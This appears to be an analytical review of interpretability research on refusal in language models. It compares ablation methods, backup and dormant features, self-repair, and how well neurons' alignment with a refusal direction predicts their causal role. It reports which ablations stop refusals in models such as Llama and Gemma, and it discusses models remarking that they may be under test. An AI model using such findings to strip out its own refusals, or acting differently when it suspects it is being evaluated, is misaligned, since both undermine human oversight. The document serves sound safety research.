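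Yeo and colleagues compared several ways to choose 20 features. Choosing by cosine similarity alone worked well in Llama 3.1 8B but failed in Gemma 2 2B. They attribute the failure to a bias towards features near the layer where they had measured the refusal direction. In tests on neurons, there was also a gap between the layers of the aligned neurons and those of the causally important ones. Choosing by estimated causal effect alone did poorly in both models, probably because the estimate was based only on the first word of the reply. The best method was to take the ten most aligned features in each layer and rank those by estimated effect.

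Some of the improvement in Gemma could have come from spreading the candidates across layers rather than from the causal estimate. The cosine-only method chose features from all layers at once, while the combined method first took candidates from each layer separately. A fairer baseline would have used cosine alone with the same number of features from each layer.

#### Features that stay dormant until others are removed

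Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) do report dormant features in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*. They also started from the most aligned features in each layer, then discarded those whose removal barely changed the probability that the reply would begin with "I". This left 110 features in Llama 3.1 8B and 2,538 in Gemma 2 2B, of which 77 and 1,656 respectively were inactive on the requests for which the method had selected them.

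When the team removed only the active features, the intervention stopped refusals on 372 requests instead of about 600 in Llama, and on 103 instead of about 280 in Gemma. Removing a feature that stays inactive should change nothing, so they conclude that some inactive features become active when others are removed. They observed this directly in both models.

The Llama result is harder to interpret. After the removal, 74% of the dormant features became active, nearly all of them on the marker that opens the text. That marker comes before the request, and a token's state in these models can't depend on later tokens, so these features can't have been responding to the harmful request. The removal itself must have changed the state at the marker. Yeo and colleagues excluded this token from their own analysis because activations there are often abnormally large. The Gemma result looks more like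 a genuine backup, since the dormant features became active on a range of tokens.

As a control, Prakash and colleagues removed equal numbers of randomly chosen active features. This stopped no refusals in Llama and five in Gemma. The selected features therefore matter, but the control doesn't show that alignment is the reason. Showing that would require comparing them with unaligned features that had passed the same causal filter.

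They also found a second group of features by modelling how features interact, without ranking them by cosine with r. In Llama, removing only this group stopped refusals on 330 of the 372 requests. It also silenced some of the original features and reduced the activation of the rest by 81% on average. So the second group seems to act largely through the aligned features, and a search by alignment alone could have missed it. In Gemma, removing the second group had almost no effect.

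### One neuron's share of a distributed signal

If 10 to 13 blocks supply 50% to 63% of the refusal direction, the average block in the set supplies about 5%. Suppose an MLP block with 6,144 neurons supplies this average share. If all its neurons contributed equally, each would supply about 0.0008% of the refusal direction. If only 1% of them contributed, each would supply about 0.08%. Real shares are surely uneven, and some neurons push the other way, so one neuron could supply much more. But even a neuron that stands out within its block may contribute little to the refusal direction overall.

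An active neuron can have little effect when removed alone. If four neurons each add 1 along r and the model refuses whenever the total reaches 2, removing one neuron leaves 3, so the model still refuses. Yet each neuron supplied a quarter of the signal, and removing three of them would stop the refusal. Removing a silent neuron also leaves the refusal in place, but because that neuron added nothing to the total.

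| Neuron | Alignment score | Direct contribution | Effect of removing it alone | Effect of adding it to a joint removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of several active writers | High | Positive | Little or none | Can be large |
| Dormant backup | High | Zero | None | Can be large |
| Permanently silent neuron | High | Zero | None | None |
| Early harm detector | Low | Near zero | Can be large | Can be large |

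The alignment score doesn't distinguish between the active writer, the dormant backup and the silent neuron. Measuring activations identifies the active writer, but only a joint removal separates the dormant backup from the silent neuron.

Frank gives an example from attention heads in Phi-4-mini, with human judges deciding which replies were refusals. The unmodified model refused all 33 requests in the judged sample. It refused 32 with the gate head removed and 8 with ten heads removed across several layers.

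## What an ablation can and cannot show

Frank's results with one head and with ten show that the measured effect of an ablation depends on what else the researcher has removed. It also depends on the value that replaces the original activation.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

An ablation replaces a neuron's activation a with a reference value a₀, which changes the neuron's output by (a₀ − a)w. Researchers commonly choose a₀ in one of three ways.

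- **Zero ablation** sets the activation to zero. It asks what the model would do if the neuron wrote nothing.
- **Mean ablation** uses the neuron's average activation over a set of prompts. It asks what difference the neuron's departure from its usual level makes on this prompt, so the answer depends on the set.
- **Resample ablation** uses the neuron's activation on another prompt. It asks what difference it makes that the neuron responded to this prompt and not to the other one. Results vary with the other prompt, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternatives each time. Copying an activation from one run into another is also called activation patching.

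Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a harmful request and 3 on a harmless version of it. Its write vector has length 1 and its alignment score is 0.2.

| Reference value | New activation | Amount removed along r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | 1.0 |
| Mean of the two prompts | 4 | 0.2 |
| Value on the harmless version | 3 | 0.4 |

Zero ablation removes five times as much as mean ablation here, but the neuron also supplies 0.6 of that 1.0 on the harmless version.

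Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on one scale. For a pair of contrasting prompts, they define the dose of an ablation as

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where v is the new activation, m the midpoint of the neuron's activations on the two prompts, and Δ its activation on the other prompt minus its activation on this one. The original activation has a dose of 1, the midpoint 0, and the other prompt's activation −1. In the example, m is 4 and Δ is −2, so zero ablation has a dose of −4. It goes well past the value on the harmless version. The smaller the difference between the two activations, the larger this overshoot can be.

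Ahmad and colleagues treat doses between −1 and 1 as the natural range. This definition is narrow because it is based on only two prompts. An activation of zero could be ordinary for this neuron on other text.

### Ordinary contributions and forced activations

A researcher can also set an activation to a value the neuron never takes. Suppose our neuron stays between −1 and 6 on a large and varied set of prompts, and a researcher sets it to −50. If the model stops refusing, we learn that adding a large negative multiple of the neuron's write vector to the residual stream can stop refusals. Adding it directly, without changing the neuron, would have the same effect, so the experiment doesn't show what the neuron does at its usual activations.

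The alignment score should also predict effects better when the researcher forces activations than in an ordinary ablation. When every neuron is set to the same activation, direct contributions vary only with the score and the length of the write vector. Predicting the effects of forced activations is therefore weak evidence that the score predicts ordinary contributions.

Activations that are each within their natural range can still form an unnatural combination. Rushing and Nanda (2024) warn in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that an ablation can create combinations that no input would produce and that models were not trained to handle. One symptom is a change in the length of the residual stream. Removing a component often shortens it, and the final normalisation then amplifies everything that remains.

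Rushing and Nanda measured how often ablating one attention head shrank the residual stream in Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the tokens where the head contributed most. The stream shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zeroing a head in the last layer sometimes raised the score of the correct next word, although the head had been raising that score itself. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

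### Necessity and sufficiency

A neuron is necessary for refusal on a given prompt if ablating it stops the model from refusing. It is sufficient if giving it the activation it has on a refused prompt makes the model refuse a prompt it would otherwise answer. Few single neurons are likely to meet either definition, so researchers measure how much the probability of refusal changes.

A neuron can have one of the two properties without the other. Suppose neurons P and Q each add 1 along r on a harmful request, and the model refuses whenever the total is at least 1.

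| Neurons removed | Total along r | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | Refuses |
| P | 1 | Refuses |
| Q | 1 | Refuses |
| P and Q | 0 | Answers |

This is a logical OR, the simplest case of the redundancy described earlier. Either neuron alone is enough to keep refusal on, so only ablating both reveals their effect.

If refusal instead required a total of 2, removing either neuron would stop it. Each single ablation would make the removed neuron seem solely responsible, although neither neuron would be sufficient on its own. Adding up the single effects therefore underestimates the neurons' combined effect in the first case and overestimates it in the second.

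Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured something close to an OR in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads are responsible for much of the model's preference for the correct name. Removing all three lowered the correct name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their contribution. Removing the backups as well lowered the lead by 1.9 times the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

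One method for finding backups compares the effect of ablating each component before and after removing the main heads, since a backup's effect grows once those heads are gone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.94 at picking out the eight known backups, against 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. It did less well across 12 tests on four mechanisms, where its rank correlation with independently measured compensation averaged only 0.12.

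Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component, so no ranking based on those measurements could separate the two. The proof doesn't cover the alignment score, which needs no activations. A high score could therefore still suggest candidates for a joint ablation, including neurons that never activate.

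### When patching and ablation must disagree

Tests of sufficiency and necessity can give different answers even without redundancy, because they measure different quantities. Khemais (2026) proves this in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, even for a model where nothing compensates for an ablation.

The proof uses an idealised model in which components add fixed vectors, scaled by their activations, and a linear formula turns the sum into a decision. Let β be the effect of one unit of a neuron's activation on the decision score. Let a_A and a_B be its activations on prompts A and B. If the researcher intervenes while the model processes prompt B, the score changes by

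patching in the activation from A: β(a_A − a_B)

ablating to zero: −βa_B

Patching measures the effect of the difference in a neuron's activation between the two prompts, while ablation measures the effect of its activation level on one of them. The two results differ for every neuron that affects the decision (β ≠ 0) and is active on prompt A (a_A ≠ 0).

Khemais's construction can be adapted to refusal. Suppose the model refuses when the score is positive, and three neurons with β = 1 each have an activation of 1 on a harmful request and −0.5 on a harmless one. Their contributions plus a constant 0.5 give a score of 3.5 on the harmful request and −1 on the harmless one.

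| Intervention | Score on harmful request | Score on harmless request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.5 (refuses) | −1 (answers) |
| Patch one neuron from the harmful request | – | 0.5 (refuses) |
| Zero one neuron | 2.5 (refuses) | −0.5 (answers) |
| Zero all three | 0.5 (refuses) | 0.5 (refuses) |

Patching any one of the three neurons causes a refusal, but zeroing any one changes neither response. Zeroing all three removes everything that distinguishes the two requests, and the model then refuses both. A researcher who counted only refusals of harmful requests would see no change and might conclude that the three neurons had nothing to do with refusal.

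Khemais tested the theory on small transformers trained to look up values, where a marker indicated whether the network had to decode the key first. In one network, patching a single MLP block changed the answer in 85% of cases, but ablating the block left 57% of answers correct. A larger ablation can also reverse the effect of a smaller one. In another network, removing one attention head made the network decode nearly every key, including those that needed no decoding, but removing the same layer's MLP block as well made it stop decoding altogether.

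A companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026), compared patching and ablation in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, on the same kind of task with names. On all five sentence pairs, the effects of patching and ablating the same components differed by 0.22 to 0.85, on a scale where 1 means that patching fully recovered the original answer. The theory doesn't predict the size of these gaps, so they confirm that the two interventions have different effects but don't test the formulas.

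### Self-repair

In a real network, later components also respond to an ablation. By 2022, researchers had noticed the backup heads in GPT-2 small and suspected that the model had learned to cope with missing parts because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a model trained without dropout, which ruled it out as the general explanation.

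*The Hydra Effect* found that when one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer increased its contribution. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's preferred word, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the score lost to the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda extended this in 2024 to individual attention heads, several model families and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the output score minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if removing a head that contributed 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, and the model's prediction improved.

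They identified two mechanisms. The final normalisation step made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, by amplifying what remained. The other is the removal of erasure. Suppose an early component adds x to a word's score, and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons in the last MLP layer often did much of this work, but not always the same ones. For one head, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined. (Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general is the release of opposition that was already present before the ablation.)

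A small ablation effect therefore doesn't prove that a component is unimportant. With erasure, the small effect is accurate in one sense, because the component's net contribution in the intact model is 0.3x. With a dormant backup, the small effect is more misleading, because the original component was producing the contribution until it was ablated.

Self-repair is a bigger problem for measuring a correlation than for finding the most important components. Rushing and Nanda point out that importance is so unevenly distributed that losing a fraction of each effect rarely changes which components stand out. But a test of the alignment score has to compare neurons across the whole range, and uneven repair could reorder those with moderate effects. McGrath and colleagues add that more important components may be more robust to ablation, which would shrink the differences the score is supposed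 to predict. Both teams ablated attention heads or whole layers, so the amount of repair could be quite different for a single MLP neuron.

### Removing only the component along the refusal direction

An ordinary ablation removes a neuron's whole output, most of which is usually perpendicular to the refusal direction. Component-only ablation removes just the part that the alignment score concerns. With r scaled to length one, the write vector splits into two parts:

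w = (w · r)r + w⊥

where w⊥ is perpendicular to r. Component-only ablation changes the neuron's output from aw to

aw − a(w · r)r = aw⊥

For the neuron with a score of 0.2 and an activation of 5, subtracting a(w · r)r removes a vector of length 1 and leaves one of length 4.9. To remove only the part due to the activation's difference from a reference value a₀, a researcher would subtract (a − a₀)(w · r)r instead.

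The researcher can make the change while the model runs or edit the write vector permanently. Khemais proves that both methods give identical results for a single component, as long as everything downstream can respond. In the small transformers, the results differed by less than 0.00001 logits, which is rounding error.

Comparing a component-only ablation with a full one tests whether the neuron's effect runs through r:

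| Full ablation | Component-only ablation | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal falls | Refusal falls about as much | The neuron acts mainly through r |
| Refusal falls | Little change | The neuron acts through other directions |
| Little change | Refusal falls | The rest of the neuron's output works against refusal |
| Little change | Little change | The neuron is inactive, redundant or irrelevant |

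This check is the closest to the alignment claim, but it doesn't test the score separately from the activation. At a given layer and token, removing a component of size 1 along r is the same operation whichever neuron supplied it. The result also needs to be compared with removing an equal amount along a random direction, because any disturbance might affect refusal slightly. Feng and colleagues ran the reverse experiment in QwQ-32B, preserving the component along r while changing the rest.

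### A study that would answer the question

A decisive study would sample neurons from the whole range of alignment scores. Nearly all neurons score close to zero, so a random sample would contain few highly aligned ones. In the 28-layer model with 2,048 dimensions, a researcher could divide each layer's neurons into ten bands by score, from the most negative to the most positive, and take 20 neurons from each band, for a total of 5,600. Fully ablating each neuron on 200 prompts, then repeating this with component-only ablation, would take 2.24 million runs. Each run would be short because the model only has to read the prompt.

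Sampling this way over-represents extreme scores, which would inflate the correlation between score and effect. The researcher should weight each band by the total number of neurons it contains.

Each highly aligned neuron needs a weakly aligned control from the same layer, with a similar activation and a write vector of similar length. Differences in their effects on refusal should then mostly reflect alignment. Feng and colleagues matched their random neurons only for number and layer. That suited their question, but here it would leave activation as a rival explanation. Gong and colleagues used stricter controls. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth, in the damage their removal caused and in how much it changed the model's output. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups, so the size of the disturbance couldn't explain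 the original result.

Matched pairs show whether alignment matters when activation is equal. But someone who has only the weights doesn't know the activations, so the study should also report how well the alignment score predicts ablation effects in the unmatched sample.

After ablating neurons one at a time, the researcher would ablate groups of 10, 100 and 500 from the same band, along with matched groups of controls. A joint effect larger than the sum of the single effects would suggest redundancy. Repeating the single ablations after removing the most aligned group could reveal dormant backup neurons. Each ablation should set a neuron to its average activation on harmless prompts that the model answers, with resample ablation as a check.

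The study should record both the state's projection on the refusal direction and the probability of refusal. It must measure the projection at a later layer than the neuron's. At the neuron's own layer, ablation necessarily changes the projection by the neuron's direct contribution, so an aligned neuron would pass the test automatically. The study should express the probability as log-odds, which avoid the problem with log-probability described earlier.

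The prompts should include harmful requests that the model refuses, harmless ones that it answers, borderline cases, and harmless ones that it wrongly refuses, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The wrongly refused prompts help separate refusal from the recognition of harm, because a neuron that drives refusal in general should affect the model's responses to them too, while one that responds only to real danger may not. Testing the harmless prompts that the model answers would also catch the case in Khemais's example, where an ablation makes the model refuse everything.

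None of this requires the model to write anything harmful. The researcher can read the probability of a refusal from the model's predictions for the first few words of its reply, without generating the reply. The researcher needs full replies only to check that these probabilities match real refusals, and can get those replies from harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses. Reasoning models are harder to test this way because they write out their reasoning before they answer.

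The researcher should compute the refusal direction from one set of prompts, fit any predictors on a second, and report results on a third. The main result would be the rank correlation between alignment score and ablation effect, within each layer and across the model. The researcher should compare it with the same correlation for the dot product, the activation-weighted contribution, and gradient times activation. Measured effects are noisy, so even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1. Comparing the effects measured on two halves of the prompts would show how high a correlation is possible.

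An auditor can't infer the size of an effect from a good ranking alone. The score must also be calibrated, so that if it predicts an average drop of 0.1 in log-odds for a group of neurons, the average drop on held-out prompts is close to 0.1. Khemais's experiments show that a measurement can rank cases well without being calibrated. In the first 14 ablations, a clear gap in the size of one measurement separated the cases where the idealised model predicted the network's behaviour well from those where it didn't. Khemais then fixed a cutoff and applied it to 39 ablations, 25 of them new. The rank correlation was still strong, at −0.83, but nine of the 39 fell on the wrong side of the cutoff.

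## Tests of aligned neurons in refusal

So far, researchers have run much smaller tests than this on refusal. Kazemi and colleagues compared the most aligned neuron in each of seven models with a neuron they had chosen by another method. Feng and colleagues measured the alignment of up to 30,000 neurons in one model, then tested how much of those neurons' joint effect on refusal acted through the refusal direction. So we have alignment scores for a few single neurons but hardly any causal tests of those neurons, and a careful causal test that covers only large groups.

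### The most aligned neuron in seven models

Kazemi and colleagues studied five Qwen3 models (1.7 to 32 billion parameters) and two Llama-3.1 models (8 and 70 billion). In each model they took a difference-of-means refusal direction r from one layer, scored every neuron in that layer against it, and recorded the highest absolute score. They compared the top-scoring neuron with the one they had chosen by a gradient-and-activation method, which searches many layers. The table's last two columns show how many layers earlier the chosen neuron was and whether the two were the same.

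| Model | Highest absolute score | Chance maximum | Share of squared length along r | Layers earlier | Same neuron? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.186 | 0.096 | 3.5% | 0 | Yes |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.201 | 0.088 | 4.0% | 5 | No |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.200 | 0.070 | 4.0% | 6 | No |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.099 | 0.064 | 1.0% | 6 | No |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.144 | 0.065 | 2.1% | 6 | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.148 | 0.071 | 2.2% | 1 | No |
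| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.168 | 0.052 | 2.8% | 0 | Yes |

The top score was 1.5 to 3.2 times the chance maximum. Even in Qwen3-14B, which had the weakest result, random write vectors would produce a score this high with probability at most about 3 in 100 million. But at least 96% of each write vector's squared length comes from components perpendicular to r.

Some of the seven results depend more than others on the assumption that write vectors spread evenly over all directions. In Qwen3-14B, the top score of 0.099 would be ordinary if the write vectors and r were confined to about 2,100 of the 5,120 dimensions. In Llama-3.1-70B, the top score of 0.168 would be ordinary only if they were confined to fewer than 800 of the 8,192 dimensions. I therefore have little confidence in the Qwen3-14B result and much more in the Llama-3.1-70B one.

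The table also lists only one aligned neuron per model, so it doesn't show how much more aligned that neuron is than the others in its layer. If fifty others scored almost as high, ranking first would mean little.

#### What the comparison leaves out

In all seven models, forcing the chosen neuron's activation changed whether the model refused. Because the researchers set the activations artificially, this is weak evidence about what the neurons normally contribute to refusal.

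To test whether alignment predicts a neuron's causal role, we need an alignment score and a measured causal effect for the same neuron. The comparison provides both for only two neurons, the ones on which the methods agreed. In the other five models, Kazemi and colleagues report no causal test of the most aligned neuron, so it could have a large effect on refusal or none. They also don't report how the chosen neuron ranks by alignment within its own layer. It could be second out of 12,288 or somewhere in the middle, which would have opposite implications for the score.

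Both gaps would take little work to fill. Ranking the chosen neurons requires a refusal direction for each of their layers and one cosine for each neuron in those layers. Testing the most aligned neurons means repeating an existing experiment on one more neuron per model. Even then, there would be only two neurons per model, all picked for being extreme in some way. Estimating a correlation between score and effect would also require many neurons with ordinary scores, and the paper has no such data.

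The scores are also absolute values, so they don't show whether a neuron's write vector points towards or away from the refusal direction r. In Qwen3-1.7B, the neuron that both methods picked has a strongly negative activation on harmful requests, so it pushes the state towards refusal along r only if its write vector points away from r. If its signed score is positive, the neuron writes against r on these requests, and any contribution it makes to refusing them must come from the part of its output perpendicular to r.

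#### Why the chosen neurons lie earlier

The two methods agreed in two of the seven models, where the gradient method chose the most aligned neuron. The alignment ranking covered only the layer that supplied the refusal direction, so the methods could agree only when the gradient method chose a neuron from that layer. It did so only in those two models, so the methods agreed in both models where agreement was possible, though two cases are very few.

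The gradient method searched all layers according to one appendix of the paper, but only the first two-thirds according to another. If the second description is right, a match in Qwen3-32B was impossible, because that model's refusal direction comes from layer 46 of 64, outside the searched range.

In the other four mismatches, the refusal direction came from a layer within the first two-thirds, so the limit can't explain why the chosen neuron lay earlier. Another possible explanation is that researchers choose the layer for r by how well the direction works as an intervention on the whole model. By that layer, earlier components may already have done much to determine whether the model will refuse. A neuron that helps determine this would then lie some layers before the one where r is clearest, and the best-aligned neuron in that later layer might only add to a signal that earlier components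 started.

When cosine similarity failed to find the right autoencoder features in Gemma, Yeo and colleagues suspected a related bias towards the direction's own layer. They also acknowledge that a search limited to aligned features can only be as good as the refusal direction it uses. Scoring each layer's neurons against that layer's own refusal direction would remove the restriction to a single layer, but researchers would have to show that each of those directions affects refusal.

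### How independent are the two methods?

Kazemi and colleagues treat the two matches as agreement between independent methods. If the gradient method had picked a neuron at random from the right layer, its chance of picking the most aligned one would have been 1 in 6,144 in Qwen3-1.7B and 1 in 28,672 in Llama-3.1-70B. The chance of both matches would have been about 1 in 176 million. The agreement therefore isn't luck, but its cause still needs explaining.

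In the notation used earlier, the gradient method ranks neurons by roughly

Δa × (w · g)

where g is the gradient of a refusal measure. This ranking and the alignment score can agree for at least three reasons, and only one of them supports the use of alignment as a predictor.

A good reason for the two methods to agree is that the refusal direction r may be nearly parallel to g, the direction that raises refusal. A neuron that writes along r would then also write along g, and both methods would detect this. Someone who trusts the alignment score would predict this result.

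Another possible reason is the choice of prompts. The team appears to have used the same 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests for both methods, so a chance feature of the sample, such as frequent mentions of weapons, could move the same neuron up in both rankings.

The remaining reason is the overlap derived earlier. A neuron's own output forms part of r, so a large Δa raises both scores. This could have happened here only if the team read r after the layer's neurons had written to the stream. They say only that the direction came from "a chosen layer", so it is unclear whether they did.

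The second method, which they describe as "based purely on weight geometry", therefore also depends on activations, because r comes from running the model on the same kind of contrast that gives Δa. Someone could test how much this matters by computing r on one set of requests, from activations read before the layer's MLP, and running the gradient method on a different set. If both matches survived, the near-parallel explanation would be much more plausible. My guess is that at least one would survive, since shared prompts alone seem unlikely to put the same neuron at the very top of two lists, but nobody should rely on that guess.

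### When alignment with r and alignment with g come apart

An experiment on a different kind of refusal shows that how well alignment predicts causal role depends heavily on whether r and g are parallel. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* studies questions that Qwen3-1.7B can't answer. The model either makes something up or declines with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". The paper ranks 32,768 autoencoder features by how closely each feature's direction aligns with a refusal direction, by how strongly the feature activates when the autoencoder is given the refusal direction as input, and by how much the feature's activation differs between refusals and wrong answers.

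Only one feature, which promotes the word "As", was in the top eight of all three rankings. Its cosine was 0.25 with the refusal direction used in the interventions and 0.16 with a version fitted to a larger set of questions. Chance is about 0.02, so the alignment is clear, but the vectors are far from parallel. Adding the feature's direction to the model's final state made all 30 replies that would otherwise have been wrong answers start with a refusal opening. The refusal direction had to be added at roughly twice the strength to come close to this result.

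A feature for apologies also placed in the top twenty of all three rankings, and it fired on 97% of refusals. When the author added its direction at the same strengths, none of 60 replies opened with an apology. At the higher strength, 13 of 30 opened with "There", another common start to this model's refusals. Both features looked like good candidates by alignment and activation, but one had a far stronger effect than the other.

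A third direction helps explain the difference. The author trained a vector to maximize the probability of refusal openings, which gives it much the same role as g. Its cosine was 0.64 with the "As" feature but only 0.22 with the refusal direction. The feature's strong effect fits its alignment with the direction that drives the output, and is much stronger than we would expect from its alignment with the direction that separates refusals from wrong answers.

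These are features rather than neurons, and the author added their directions but did not test removing the features from ordinary refusals. The interventions act after the last layer, where only normalisation and the output matrix remain, so they mostly test control over the first word. When the intervention made a reply open like a refusal, the reply went on to refuse only about a third of the time, and otherwise gave an answer. In a middle layer, where researchers usually look for refusal neurons, g depends on all the later layers and could be closer to r or further from it.

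### Neurons linked to remarks about being tested

Feng and colleagues began studying refusal through their work on "verbalized evaluation awareness", which is when a model remarks that a request may be a test. QwQ-32B sometimes does this in the reasoning it writes before it answers. Models tend to refuse more often when they make such remarks, and the team wanted to know whether the same neurons cause both behaviours.

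They ran the model on 176 harmful tasks, five times each, and had another language model mark the sentences that expressed a suspicion of being tested. For each of the model's 1.77 million neurons, they compared its average activation in these sentences with its average in the rest of the same reasoning, and divided the difference by the neuron's standard deviation. They then selected the 1,000 to 30,000 neurons with the largest differences in either direction.

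This selection doesn't use refusal, so it is less circular than choosing neurons by contrasting harmful and harmless requests. Only 3 of the 147 marked sentences contained explicit refusal wording. Still, the words some neurons promote suggest a connection to refusal. Of the 20 neurons with the largest differences, nine mainly promote words such as "test" and "testing", and one promotes "refuse", "avoid" and "safeguard".

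To find the refusal directions, they sampled 25 answers to each of 400 other prompts. They compared prompts the model refused at least 80% of the time with prompts it answered at least 80% of the time, and discarded the rest. This gave one direction for each of the 64 layers, read at the tokens between the user's request and the start of the reasoning. Because they sorted prompts by what the model did, the directions should reflect refusal more closely than a contrast between harmful and harmless requests would.

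A neuron counted as strongly aligned if its absolute alignment score was in the top 0.1% of its layer. Each set of neurons was compared with 1,000 random sets that had the same number of neurons in each layer.

| Neurons in the set | Strongly aligned | Strongly aligned in random sets | Ratio | Mean absolute score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.60% | 0.10% | 6.2 | 0.0152 |
| 5,000 | 0.58% | 0.09% | 6.5 | 0.0141 |
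| 10,000 | 0.43% | 0.09% | 4.7 | 0.0135 |
| 20,000 | 0.40% | 0.09% | 4.5 | 0.0130 |
| 30,000 | 0.37% | 0.09% | 4.1 | 0.0128 |

No random set reached the figure for the selected neurons at any size. The result also held when the team widened the definition to the top 0.5% (ratios of 2.2 to 5.1) and when they scored every layer against a single direction from layer 44 (ratios of 2.9 to 4.8). So neurons linked to remarks about testing are more likely than others to write along the refusal directions.

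But very few of them are strongly aligned with the refusal direction. In the largest set, 111 of 30,000 neurons were, compared with about 27 expected by chance. The set's mean absolute score was 0.0128, barely above the 0.0120 of the random sets, so a typical neuron in it is about as aligned with refusal as one picked at random.

Roughly 1,800 neurons in the whole model pass the threshold, and the 111 are about 6% of these. The experiments that follow don't include the other 94%, so they can't show whether strongly aligned neurons in general matter for refusal.

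The comparison with random neurons also has a weakness. The random sets matched the selected neurons in number and layer but not in how much their activations vary, and the team left the 50,000 neurons with the largest differences out of the random pool. Because of the same overlap, a neuron that fires differently on refused and answered prompts automatically gains some alignment. The selected neurons may well do this, because the model often refuses requests that look like tests. This could account for part of the ratio of 4.1 to 6.5. A comparison with random neurons matched for their difference in activation between refused and answered prompts would show how much.

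### Keeping only the output along the refusal direction

Feng and colleagues then tested how the selected neurons affect refusal by replacing each one's activation with its average over the parts of the reasoning that didn't mention testing. This is a form of mean ablation, so it doesn't force any activation to an unusual level.

If m is a neuron's average and a its original activation, the replacement changes the layer's output by

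Δ = (m₁ − a₁)w₁ + (m₂ − a₂)w₂ + …

where the sum runs over the selected neurons in that layer. With r scaled to length one, the part of this change along the refusal direction is (Δ · r)r. In a second version of the experiment, the team put that part back:

new output = original output + Δ − (Δ · r)r

For example, suppose a layer's original output has a component of 5 along r, and replacing the activations changes the output by −2 along r and by 6 in some perpendicular direction. The plain intervention leaves a component of 3 along r, while the second version leaves it at 5. Both make the same perpendicular change, so if the model refuses more often under the second version, the extra refusals must be due to the 2-unit difference along r.

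The team made this correction at every token and in every layer that contained selected neurons. The correction keeps each layer's output along r at the value it would have had for the input that layer received, although earlier layers may have changed that input.

Like component-only ablation, this tests whether r mediates the neurons' effect on refusal. Both versions remove almost all remarks about testing, so the comparison also holds the frequency of those remarks nearly constant.

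#### The results

The main comparison used 440 questions with three runs each. Refusal fell from 59.7% to 54.0% when the team replaced 10,000 neurons, but only to 57.3% when they also restored the part of the neurons' output along r. That part therefore accounted for 3.3 of the 5.7 percentage points, or 57% of the drop when calculated from unrounded figures.

They divided the remaining fall in refusal according to whether the model, in the unaltered run, had remarked on being tested. If it had, refusal may have fallen because the remark was no longer there to influence the answer. If it hadn't, the fall must be due to other changes inside the model. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, which they calculated by resampling the questions.

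| Neurons replaced | Fall in refusal | Due to the output along r | Runs with a remark about testing | Runs without one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 3.1 points | 51% (0 to 97) | 10% (−9 to 31) | 39% (−7 to 87) |
| 10,000 | 5.7 points | 57% (35 to 83) | 4% (−6 to 12) | 39% (16 to 62) |
| 20,000 | 9.3 points | 48% (31 to 64) | 5% (−2 to 11) | 47% (32 to 63) |

The figure for 5,000 neurons is close to useless by itself, since its interval runs from none of the effect to nearly all of it. Refusal fell so little with this set that a handful of questions can change the shares a lot. The results for the two larger sets are much firmer, and both intervals exclude zero.

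This is better evidence than any single-neuron result so far that neurons' output along a refusal direction affects refusal in ordinary use, but the effect is modest. The output of 10,000 neurons along r accounts for about 3 refusals per 100 runs, and that of 20,000 neurons for about 4 or 5.

The remaining 43% to 52% of the fall doesn't depend on the output along r, so an alignment score against r would miss it even if every activation were known exactly. The team point out that a difference of means doesn't capture every direction that influences refusal. Some of the remainder might therefore come from other refusal directions, and some from the model's unspoken sense that it is being tested, an effect for which they could only give an upper limit.

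#### Measuring refusals and measuring projections

Feng and colleagues counted actual refusals, as judged by a language model, which makes their result more informative than a test that measures only changes along the refusal direction. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) runs that more limited test on attention heads. It scores each head by the average amount the head adds along a refusal-related direction, then ablates heads and measures how much the state's projection on that direction changes, compared with ablating random heads.

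Removing a head that adds a lot along a direction will usually lower the projection onto that direction, unless later components make up the loss. This would be true even of a direction with no influence on refusal. Comparing with random heads doesn't help, because they add less along the direction to begin with. The paper acknowledges that its corresponding scan of MLP blocks finds the components that most affect "the diagnostic projection" and doesn't fully describe the circuit.

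### Which neurons produce the effect?

It would be natural to put the two findings on QwQ-32B together and conclude that the 111 strongly aligned neurons cause the fall in refusal. The experiment doesn't support this. What the second version puts back in each layer is a sum over all the selected neurons there:

(a₁ − m₁)(w₁ · r) + (a₂ − m₂)(w₂ · r) + …

Neurons with tiny scores contribute to this sum too, and there are nearly 30,000 of them.

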